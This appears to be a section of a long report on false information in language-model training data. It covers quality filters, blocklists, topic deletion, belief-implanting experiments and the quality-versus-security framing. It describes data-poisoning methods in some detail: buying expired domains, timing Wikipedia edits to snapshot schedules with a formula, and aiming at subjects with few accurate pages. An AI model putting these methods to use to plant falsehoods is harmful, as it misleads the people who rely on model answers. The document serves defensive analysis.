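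In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and compared its scores with the reliability of news outlets. The filter gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 9,900 articles from outlets that a rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With that many articles, even a small difference would have been significant, so the filter's scores were almost unrelated to the outlet's reliability. The ratings apply to whole outlets, though, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true articles.

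The same filter's scores did depend on who had written a text. It gave lower scores to high-school newspapers from rural areas, even after the researchers controlled for house prices and parents' education. It also gave lower scores to opinion pieces written in the first or second person. Such a filter could remove a correct page by Tarnwick's local historian, an amateur in a small town who writes "we" and "our", while keeping a false page that is fluently written.

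A high score can also get a page included more than once. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues give for Olmo 3, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on a topic and include the top 5% seven times. Suppose 60 correct pages about Tarnwick have middling scores and are included once each, while the tourist office gets nine polished pages into the top 5%. Those nine pages then appear 63 times in total, more than the 60 correct pages. A well-written page with an honest mistake would be repeated in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar scheme with twenty quality tiers, so the practice is current.

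### Checking whether the page is true

Some developers include accuracy in their quality criteria. For *Gaperon* (2025), a language model rated pages partly on accuracy, along with clarity, grammar, depth and other qualities. The instructions in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) put misinformation in the lowest class, with marketing and spam. But a language model can penalise only the errors it detects, and the small classifier trained on its ratings has to identify them from the text alone.

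Even a strong model has trouble finding factual errors without outside sources. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 searched Japanese news text under this condition and found 46% of the sentences with factual errors. Only 42% of the sentences it flagged contained an error. A swapped digit in a date doesn't affect the grammar or the argument, so a checker has to know the right date already or look it up.

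Looking claims up on the web helps, but it costs far more and brings in the web's own errors. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 with Google search reached an F1 score of 0.63 at identifying false claims. F1 combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect checker scores 1. Current models should do better, but a search on an obscure subject may return the same planted pages that the checker is supposed to catch.

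Developers also have little incentive to pay for such checks, because filtering out falsehoods does little to raise the benchmark scores they use to compare filters. In *Blu-WERP*, models trained on text chosen with the misinformation-aware instructions averaged 51.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for models trained on text chosen with the DCLM classifier.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash count the incorrect factual claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps in each of a sample of documents. AI agents then used these counts to design rules for choosing training text. The best rule based on the counts gave a small model a prediction error of 0.95021 bits per byte, compared with 0.95037 for the best rule based on cheaper features and 0.95181 for random choice. The gain was tiny and may have come from the reasoning counts, and Meng and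 colleagues call the cost of annotation "non-trivial". They also measured error on held-out web text, so a model that has learned a popular myth will score better if that text repeats it.

### Judging the source instead

A developer can avoid checking individual claims by deciding which websites to trust. The simplest method is a blocklist. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two public lists of low-credibility sites, one with 825 domains and the other with 2,040, into a list of 2,672. Only 193 domains appear on both, so which sites get blocked largely depends on the list a developer chooses. One of the lists also includes satire, which is false on purpose but not meant to deceive.

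Blocklists work best against established sites that publish propaganda for human readers. They do little about accidental errors, because catching them all would mean blocking nearly every site. Keeping only popular sites is no substitute for a blocklist, since *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) counts 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites.

New sites are a problem too, because nobody has rated them yet. A developer could ask a language model to judge them, but this can go wrong. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama gave one site a low rating, which matched the human rating, but explained that it could find no information about the site. It also gave a low rating to a think tank that human raters considered highly credible, citing the organisation's ideological bias. A rule that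 treats unknown sites as unreliable would exclude many newly planted pages, but also the Tarnwick history site, even after its owner corrected the date.

A developer can also repeat good sources instead of removing bad ones, which Wang and colleagues list among the ways to make pretraining more factual. If an encyclopedia's article on Tarnwick correctly gives a year as 1842 and three small sites give 1824, including the article five times means the right year appears five times and the wrong one three times. The counts are the same whether the three sites made a mistake or planted the error deliberately. The method fails if the encyclopedia has no article on Tarnwick, or if someone has edited the article to say 1824.

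Trusted sources also contain errors that their publishers have already corrected. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for such errors in public training collections. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a separate correction and leaves the original text online. In a collection of legal text for training, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test (95.5%) were still uncorrected. One French text, for example, requires records to be kept for "at least one year", but the corrected version requires two. A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and for 79% of these, the collection did not mention the retraction anywhere. A developer who repeats trusted sources in the training data would repeat these errors too.

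Gracia asked five models about the serious legal errors. When a model's answer matched either the corrected or the uncorrected version, it matched the uncorrected one 45% of the time. Another test did not show that the models had learned these errors from the collections, so the cause is unknown. An AI model did almost all of the study's reading and judging, and six of the study's quality checks failed, though the count of uncorrected laws came from a fairly simple search.

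Official corrections are useful because a developer can apply them without working out why the text was wrong. Removing retracted papers, for example, removes both honest mistakes and fraud. Among the papers whose titles matched, the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% and a paper mill or manipulated peer review for 22%.

Removing or replacing false text is probably better than labeling it. When Gracia showed models both versions of a law with dates and a correction label, the four larger models chose the right one 99–100% of the time, compared with 53% for all five models without labels. But those labels were in the prompt. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, labels on training documents did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods.

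### Adding the name of the source

A developer can also keep every page and add the name of the site it came from. In small artificial experiments, models can learn to give more weight to sources that have been reliable, and a site's name might help them do this with real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, because a model trained only with names performs worse without them.

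The benefits researchers have measured are in training speed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model learns to predict text faster when each page's full address comes before its text. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models given detailed information about each document needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of ordinary training on 100 billion. It also found that the model did not seem to use the address consistently. None of these results shows that a model trained with source names repeats fewer falsehoods.

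### How TildeOpen's developers removed Russian propaganda

Few developers describe trying to remove one government's propaganda from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attempt for a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. The model's developers, at the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, wanted to keep Russian text in the training data because Russian is one of the model's main languages.

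They first blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, drawing on bans by regulators such as Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council. They still found Russian pages with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data. This fits the earlier evidence that other sites reprint state media articles.

They filtered the remaining Russian text by subject instead of source. They used a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to sort the text into 200 clusters, then deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

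When developers group pages by topic, a new domain name doesn't help a propagandist, because a page about the invasion of Ukraine probably ends up in a cluster about war wherever it appears. The developers also don't need to decide whether each claim is true.

But the method also deletes true pages on the same subjects. It could remove an exiled Russian journalist's report from the front, a Ukrainian's diary in Russian, a historian's article about Stalin's prison camps, or pages by LGBT people in Russia about their own lives. Bergmanis and colleagues do not report how many of the deleted documents were propaganda, so the 5% figure does not show how much accurate text they lost.

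The deletion also may not reduce the proportion of false documents. If a subject has 1,000 false documents and 500 true ones, and the filter removes 90% of each, two-thirds of the remaining documents are still false. With fewer documents on the subject, the model may rely more on what it has learned from other languages. That would help if those languages cover the subject accurately, but the developers applied the topic filter only to Russian, and Pravda publishes in dozens of other languages.

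It is unclear whether the filtering worked. The five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues report measure grammar, reading comprehension, and general knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model repeats propaganda. A proper test would compare the model with one trained on the same data plus the deleted documents. It should also include factual questions about the subjects those documents covered, because a model that had learned nothing about a war would repeat little propaganda about it.

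### Which methods a planter can evade

| Method | Accidental errors | Planted falsehoods | How a planter could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Removes few | Removes few | Write well, in a style that scores highly |
| Fact-checking model | Finds the more obvious ones | Finds the more obvious ones | Choose an obscure subject |
| Blocklist | Misses most | Removes those on listed sites | Use a new domain, or post on a popular site |
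| Deleting whole topics | Removes them along with true pages | Removes them along with true pages | Write in another language, or hide the claim in a page on another topic |
| Repeating trusted sources | Can outweigh them | Can outweigh them | Get the claim into a trusted source |
| Applying official corrections | Removes those that publishers have corrected | Removes those that publishers have retracted | Publish where nobody issues corrections |

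Repeating trusted sources in the training data and applying official corrections are the most useful methods that treat planted falsehoods and honest errors alike. They don't require the developer to find every false page or guess anyone's motives. Someone planting false claims can still evade them, but getting a claim into an encyclopedia is harder than registering a domain. Neither method helps much with subjects that trusted sources don't cover.

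### A model that knows the right answer but does not use it

If a falsehood gets past the filters, a developer can train the model further on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu show that asking the model about the fact afterwards can make this correction seem either more or less effective than it was.

They used a game to test their eight models, which had learned false capitals such as Berlin for France. The game has eight cards, each showing a different city, and the true capital and the false one are among them. The model does not see the cards. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer.

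After 1,000 false statements per capital, the models chose the false city on nearly every direct question, but in the game they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. The rule's tolerance for errors explains only part of the gap between direct answers and choices in the game. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements. So even before the rule applied, the model often did not use the capital it gave when asked directly.

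But the false training did wider damage. All eight models picked the right card less often, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma 2 was affected most. Its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its new errors were other cities. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city, such as Madrid.

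A correct direct answer did not rule out an effect either. With 500 false statements per capital, the two smallest models still ranked the true capital above the false one in nearly half of cases. Those cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the right card to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the next smallest. Two models trained on the truth with different random seeds differed in this way on only about three boards at the smallest size and one and a half at the next. In the smallest model, the false training had removed nearly all of the true capital's lead, which a test that records only the top answer would miss.

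### Correcting the capitals

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models in two ways. One was further training on text that left out the countries concerned, which did not help. In one study, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The invented facts in the pretraining experiments, by contrast, faded as training went on.

In a study where false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones, training on true statements restored the models' direct answers, and they preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons. But these corrected models picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same training.

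The training apparently broke the corrected models' ability to answer true-or-false questions about the capitals, which seems to explain this result better than a surviving false belief does. The models picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct, so their answers gave almost no information about any city.

A second study added the false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to what happens on the web. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and picked the right card in 82.7% of games, down from 88.8% before the correction. These models did not differ consistently from corrected models that had never learned the falsehoods. So the dramatic failure comes from a rather artificial case, in a single model with three runs. Correcting Llama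 and Gemma made even the models without false training worse at the game, which makes those results hard to interpret.

### A number fades and a story stays

The Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires gave an inflated number and wrongly said that the police had arrested people for arson. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 answers from models trained on the posts, but only seven of those answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

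Tian and Rizoiu separated the two errors by writing new passages that combined either number, 24 or 183, with either "arrests for arson" or the accurate wording about charges. The arrest wording led to false arrest claims in 58% of answers with the correct number and 67% with the wrong one. The accurate wording led to none, even with the wrong number. Correcting only the number in these posts would therefore not have prevented the false arrest claims.

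The researchers also asked how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training on the posts continued, the number of replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text were also wrong 68 times, and those trained on corrected posts 48 times, so the false posts account for only part of the errors. None of the final models gave the correct figure.

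### How deeply a learned falsehood is held

Slocum and colleagues call this property "belief depth". They implanted 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors, and compared three ways of doing so:

- They put a persuasive instruction in the prompt.
- They used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected parameters to alter individual facts.
- They trained the model on 40,000 varied documents that treated the falsehood as true.

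One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate its maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents mostly used the false facts in tasks like these, except the most obviously false ones. Edited models generally did not, and often reproduced only one part of the claim.

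Facts learned from the documents also withstood challenges best. Telling a model that its training had included something false, and to reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its agreement with the falsehood. Most answers also stayed the same after four rounds of argument with another language model, or after up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning. When the facts were supplied in the prompt instead, the same challenges often changed the model's answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts from the prompt.

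A developer might also use these methods to correct a falsehood. The experiments tested how well the methods implant falsehoods, but the results suggest that an instruction in the prompt or a direct edit would be a fairly shallow correction. Training on varied documents that explain the true fact and its consequences seems more promising.

The same difference may explain why the implanted facts affected tasks so much more than the false capitals did. Slocum and colleagues used long, diverse documents and found that this diversity was an important reason the facts carried over to other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu used far fewer texts, all of them short statements in a few set forms. If diversity is the reason, a false claim that many people retell and elaborate would affect other tasks more than one that many sites copy, whether or not anyone planted it. The two studies also used different tasks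 and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Examining a model's internal activity does not reliably reveal such falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible, including every false claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The obvious errors were easier to detect and less stable. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

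### Does the developer have to start again?

Further training can remove a learned falsehood in the sense that the model stops giving the false answer, so training a new model from scratch without the falsehood is not the only option. Truthful training restored the right capitals in nearly every direct comparison. Ordinary post-training also weakened the planted brand preferences in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

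The claim is easier to defend if removal means that no effect remains. Graf and colleagues measured which brand a model preferred, but the experiments with false capitals show that a model can prefer the right answer and still get other tasks wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that false comparisons survived post-training even in direct answers. But effects do not always remain. When models had learned the false capitals in addition to true ones, correction left no consistent difference between them and models that had never learned the false ones.

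Tian and Rizoiu could measure these effects because they had trained matching models on true statements. A developer of a commercial model has no matching model for comparison. The best available substitute is to test a corrected fact in several tasks that depend on it, and to check for the whole false story as well as its most recognisable detail. An output check like the one Alber and colleagues built for medical claims can also catch false statements that the correction missed.

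Retraining from scratch would not guarantee a clean model either, because the developer would first have to find the false pages. A filter that missed the tourist office's nine polished pages about Tarnwick would miss them again, and the new model could learn the false date of 1824 too. Adding correct, varied pages about the town would help even if the developer never found the false ones.

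## Why is this usually handled as data quality and not as security?

The tourist office's polished pages about Tarnwick and the local historian's typing mistake go through the same filters, which developers describe as tools for data quality. Graf and colleagues point out that nobody designed these filters to detect text inserted by an attacker. Laws, standards and official guidance are more divided than developers' practice. Most class deliberate poisoning as a security problem, and guidance from six government agencies covers honest errors too.

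### How laws and standards divide the problem

The European Union's AI Act covers false training data in two articles. Article 10, on data governance, requires training data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", whatever their cause. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives this as the wording in force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 treats errors and attacks separately. On the Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", while paragraph 5 requires resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through data poisoning.

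Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as dividing problems by intent, with accidents under robustness and deliberate acts under cybersecurity. They call the split artificial. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both accidents and deliberate acts, and the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of compliance, so the two laws' definitions of cybersecurity conflict. The split is also fairly new. The 2019 expert guidelines that the AI Act builds on put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its first draft of the Act.

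This scheme treats the historian's 1824 as a matter of robustness and the tourist office's as a matter of cybersecurity, though a developer who sees only the text can't tell which paragraph applies. The standards also differ, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over accidental causes than over attackers. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but a developer has no more control over the historian's website than over the tourist office's.

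None of this yet protects someone who asks a chatbot about Tarnwick. Articles 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or university applications. General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

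In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also keeps the two subjects apart. *NIST AI 600-1*, its profile of generative AI risks, has 12 categories, including separate ones for information integrity and information security. Another category, confabulation, covers false answers that a model makes up. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during training, so an honest mistake cannot count as poisoning, however much damage it does.

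OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, makes a similar division in its 2025 list for language-model applications, where data and model poisoning is fourth and misinformation is ninth. But it counts both as security risks, so OWASP at least does not treat false answers as purely a matter of quality.

The clearest exception to the division by intent is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that third-party data may contain inaccurate information "either unintentionally or through malicious intent", and advises organisations to check for both. It even covers accidental duplicates. However, the guidance is only advice, and it is meant mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government agencies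 and defence contractors.

Bug-bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, have tended to exclude false answers that have no further consequences. When OpenAI opened its programme in April 2023, the rules excluded reports about the content of a model's answers unless the problem had a further effect on security. Google's criteria of October 2023 covered manipulation of training data only where the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Under those rules, nobody would have earned a reward for reporting a chatbot that answered 1824, even with proof that the tourist office had planted the date. Companies revise these rules often, so the current ones may be broader.

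### How good are the reasons for the data-quality view?

False information is usually handled as data quality partly because a developer cannot tell from a page whether its author meant to deceive. Many security measures don't depend on knowing anyone's intent, though. A bank locks an account after several wrong passwords, whether the person typing is a thief or a forgetful customer. Intent matters more after a developer removes false pages, because someone who planted them may come back with new ones.

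As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners take slow change in a working system's data as a sign of ordinary drift and abrupt change as a sign of an attacker. This rule would work badly for web pages, because someone planting false information can add two pages a month for years, and an honest mistake in a news agency's report can reach hundreds of sites in an afternoon.

The tourist office also doesn't break into anything when it publishes a false page on its own sites, and it needs no authorisation to do so. Article 15 seems to assume some kind of intrusion, since it refers to "unauthorised" people and to vulnerabilities. It is therefore debatable whether paragraph 5 covers the office's pages, although the paragraph names data poisoning without specifying how the attacker must reach the data.

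Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if a model without AI did the same job. This weakness would pass the test, because the tourist office's pages would have no effect on a table of founding dates that an expert had compiled from town records. Passing the test does not settle whether a court would call the weakness a vulnerability.

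An attack on a learning system has never required a break-in. NIST describes one of the earliest poisoning attacks, in which attackers send spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A spam filter that learns from these messages starts to block legitimate email as well. Security researchers study this attack even though anyone can send an email.

Developers can also argue that accidental errors are far more common than planted ones, so a team with limited time would remove more false statements by working on accidental errors. They are almost certainly right about the frequency, though a count would require knowing why thousands of people wrote what they did. But a few planted pages that repeat the same false claim can matter more than many scattered mistakes. The argument therefore justifies working on data quality first, but not leaving deliberate planting unaddressed.

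Another reason is that the same methods work on both kinds of error. The NSA and its partners recommend countering deliberately planted false information with fact-checking, comparing sources, quality control, and adding enough good data to outnumber the bad. All of these would also help against the historian's mistake.

The overlap is smaller than it looks, because some cleaning methods work only when errors do visible damage. NIST describes a method that tests each training example and drops it if adding it makes the model less accurate. A page that changes only the answer about Tarnwick would hardly affect a general accuracy test, so the method would keep it. Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest of the data, which might catch gibberish, but a fluent page about a small town looks like thousands of other pages.

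The best reason to treat false pages as a data-quality problem is that there is usually no single fault to repair. A programmer can stop an attack that exploits a software flaw by fixing the flaw, but when a model learns from a false page, every part of the system has worked as intended. The crawler copied a public page, the filter accepted good English, and the model learned what the page contained. The NSA and its partners concede that filtering out false data at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

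### Two attacks with specific fixes

Some ways of planting false material depend on a single fault. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that work because the data a developer downloads can differ from what someone checked earlier. Neither attack involves breaking into a computer.

Split-view poisoning is one way to plant false data in a training set. Large image collections often consist only of a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Those images can change even though the list stays the same. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses.

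Carlini and colleagues checked ten such collections and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for $60 a year or less. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is roughly 41,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because its creators had taken nearly a year to assemble it, and some domains had expired in that time.

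To see whether anyone still downloaded the older collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted image the label they had chosen.

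That experiment concerns images, and a buyer of an expired domain cannot change the captions. The other attack, frontrunning, is more relevant to false statements because it alters Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but many developers train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia. If a false edit is live when the program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

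English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the program copied articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach an article:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

Suppose the last snapshot started at midnight and reached the Tarnwick article at 09:40. If the next one starts at 01:00, the program should reach the article at about 10:40. Somebody changes 1842 to 1824 at 10:15, and an editor changes it back at 11:00. Visitors could see the wrong date for 45 minutes, but anyone who later trains on that snapshot gets the wrong date too.

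The attacker has to edit an article shortly before the program arrives, because an editor may undo an earlier edit and a later one misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues compared their predictions with 18 months of real edits and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These estimates account only for timing. The researchers edited no articles, and Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried to change thousands of them.

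Both attacks have specific fixes. The maintainer of a collection can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents. The user's program recomputes the code after downloading the file and discards the file if the codes differ. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections about the problem, and six of the collections now include checksums. The researchers also added the check to the most popular download program.

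This fix also discards harmless images, because cropping or resizing an image changes its checksum. One collection from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them probably harmless.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when a given article will be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to deal with vandalism. If the copying takes 24 hours, an edit that survives for 2.5 hours has only about a 10% chance of being live when its article is copied. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits within that day, compared with 50% if the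 wait were five minutes.

The delay would also improve data quality, because editors correct honest mistakes during that day too. Copying in random order would help only against an adversary, since people who make honest mistakes don't time them to match a snapshot.

### Why the same fixes do not stop an open network

The Pravda network publishes false news openly on its own domains, and none of these fixes would affect it.

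| | Expired domain | Timed Wikipedia edit | Network of false news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | Nobody checks that the file is still the original | The program copies the article before editors react | Developers collect public pages |
| Does the material change after somebody has checked it? | Yes | Yes, for a short time | No |
| Specific fix | Checksums | Random order, or a delay | None |
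| Who can apply it | Maintainers and users of the collection | Wikipedia | – |

A checksum can confirm that a file is unchanged but not that its contents are true. For a Pravda article, it would confirm only that the developer downloaded exactly what the network published. A one-day delay would not help either, because the articles stay online and the network's editors do not want to correct them.

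Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that general web crawls such as Common Crawl are harder to protect. There is no trusted original copy of the web to compare them with, and no curator reviews changes to pages. The researchers suggest developers might accept an item only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA and its partners recommend this approach for crawled data.

Such a rule would stop a single false page, but it could make coordinated falsehoods more influential. The tourist office's dozens of sites would pass, and so would a story that fifty Pravda sites had copied. The rule would also remove the right date for Tarnwick if only one page gave it. To work against deliberate planting, the rule has to count independent sources instead of websites, which requires finding out who runs each site.

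Graf and colleagues propose measures for comments that strangers post on other people's pages, which fall somewhere between the two cases. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately from the article above them, and could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Site owners could require an account to comment. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them. These measures rely on the difference between the owner's text and the text that strangers add to a trusted page, and that difference doesn't exist when a network puts false text on its own sites.

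### What an average error rate misses

Planted falsehoods may still be better treated as a security problem than as a data-quality one, even though there is no patch for them. The strongest argument for this is that an adversary chooses which answers to change, and a few changed answers hardly change an average score.

Suppose a model is asked when each of 10,000 towns was founded and gets 9,000 right. Somebody then plants pages that change ten of the right answers, so everyone who asks about one of those ten towns gets the wrong date. The model's accuracy falls from 90% to 89.9%. If the developer tests it on a random sample of 1,000 towns, there is about a 35% chance that the sample includes none of the ten. Even if it includes one or two, the developer wouldn't notice the drop, because the result normally varies by about a percentage point from sample to sample.

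Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, deliberately trained a chat version of Llama 2 further on false claims about climate change. Some of its answers were easy to recognise as faulty, such as a bare statement that global warming is a hoax, but others were more plausible. When asked about melting ice, it answered that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, when the true rise was almost 10 centimetres. Its answers on unrelated subjects remained accurate and helpful. Fore and colleagues conclude that somebody inside a company could plant falsehoods on one subject without affecting tests on others. Their false text was far more concentrated than it would be in a web crawl, so the experiment is better evidence of what tests can miss than of how easily the open web could have this effect.

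NIST similarly distinguishes attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, which ordinary measures of accuracy usually reveal, from attacks on a few chosen cases, which it calls "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It also describes attacks on a whole group of similar cases, where the number of planted examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. Researchers demonstrated this with classifiers, but attacks on language models probably also need the fewest planted examples when they target rarely mentioned subjects.

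An adversary can also test a false page before publishing it. Graf and colleagues note that anyone can run the filters that open developers release and rewrite a page until it passes. This made little difference for their own test comments, but an attacker who writes the whole page would have more to gain.

Graf and colleagues also suggest that languages with little text online may be easier to attack. An average over all languages would hide the effect, just as an average over 10,000 towns would.

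This supports the security view only where someone has a reason to attack. Nobody gains much from a wrong founding date for most of the 10,000 towns. The developer would need to know which answers are worth money or votes to someone. Security teams routinely ask this, but a quality score doesn't measure it.

### What changes with the label

A developer who treats false pages as a quality problem will normally leave them to the people who assemble the data. Treating them as a security problem spreads responsibility across the whole supply chain. The NSA and its partners want dataset curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they released it. They want model developers to provide assurances about their training data, and customers to check those assurances. They also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks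 not to use crawled data until some system for establishing trust exists. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much academic research.

The certificates may also guarantee less than they seem to, because the model developers' assurance covers only known compromised data. A developer who has never looked for planted pages could sign it honestly. Evidence of how the developer looked for such pages, and of what the filters caught in a test, would be more useful, and is also requested in the guidance.

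The AI Act requires both technical and organisational measures for robustness, but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether organisational measures are implicitly required for cybersecurity too. They would matter a good deal for planted falsehoods, because much of the useful work is organisational, such as following investigations of propaganda networks, learning about new domains, and deciding what to do when a trusted site changes hands.

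The label also changes what developers test. A quality team measures how often the model is wrong on average, while a security team measures how little effort it would take to make the model wrong about something that matters. Suppose a developer lists 200 questions about medicines and finds that the training data contains an average of 5,000 accurate pages on each, but only 12 on one rarely used drug. The high average wouldn't protect that drug, and an attacker would start there. To test the worst case, the developer would find the questions with the fewest accurate pages, add false pages about them to a test collection, and measure how many it takes to change the model's answers. Training a large model for each test would be too expensive, so in practice the developer would use small models or further train an existing one.

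Whether a problem is labeled as data quality or security also affects what developers choose to publish. A developer who finds a wrong date can announce the correction without doing harm, and others can use it. Publishing a list of blocked domains is riskier, because it shows a network's operators which ones to replace. Carlini and colleagues told the affected maintainers about the flaws and proposed fixes, which is normal practice in security research. Someone who finds a false claim on fifty websites has no obvious maintainer to tell, and would have to notify each developer that collected the pages.

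Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data and filters give attackers more information to use. But publishing also lets outside researchers search for false pages, measure how many get past the filters, and find planted text that the developers missed.

Calling something a security problem can also lead people to look in the wrong place. A team that took Schneier's phrase "poisoning AI training data" literally would search the training data for the hot-dog ranking and find nothing, while the search system kept returning the page.

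The type of case is therefore a better guide than a single label for all false pages.

| Case | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A typing mistake on one site | Data quality | The author will not try to get around the correction |
| A popular myth | Data quality | Many people repeat it, and no one directs them |
| Propaganda written for people | Data quality, with deliberate decisions about sources | It can do harm even if nobody aimed it at models |
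| An expired domain or a timed Wikipedia edit | Security | There is a specific gap to close |
| A trigger phrase that sets off planted behaviour | Security | Ordinary questions will not reveal it |
| Many sites that plant the same false claim | Both | The answer needs correcting, and the planter may adapt |

For the last of these, a developer could start with the quality measures, adding varied and accurate pages on the subject and giving more weight to trusted sources. The security work would come afterwards and include looking for other sites with the same owner, warning other developers, and asking the model the same questions again after each new crawl.

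Developers will often not know whether a case belongs in the first row or the last. Waiting for proof of intent would be a mistake where a wrong answer could hurt someone and few accurate pages exist. A worst-case test would be excessive for the founding date of Tarnwick but reasonable for the safe dose of a rarely used drug, even if the only false page found so far looks like a typo.
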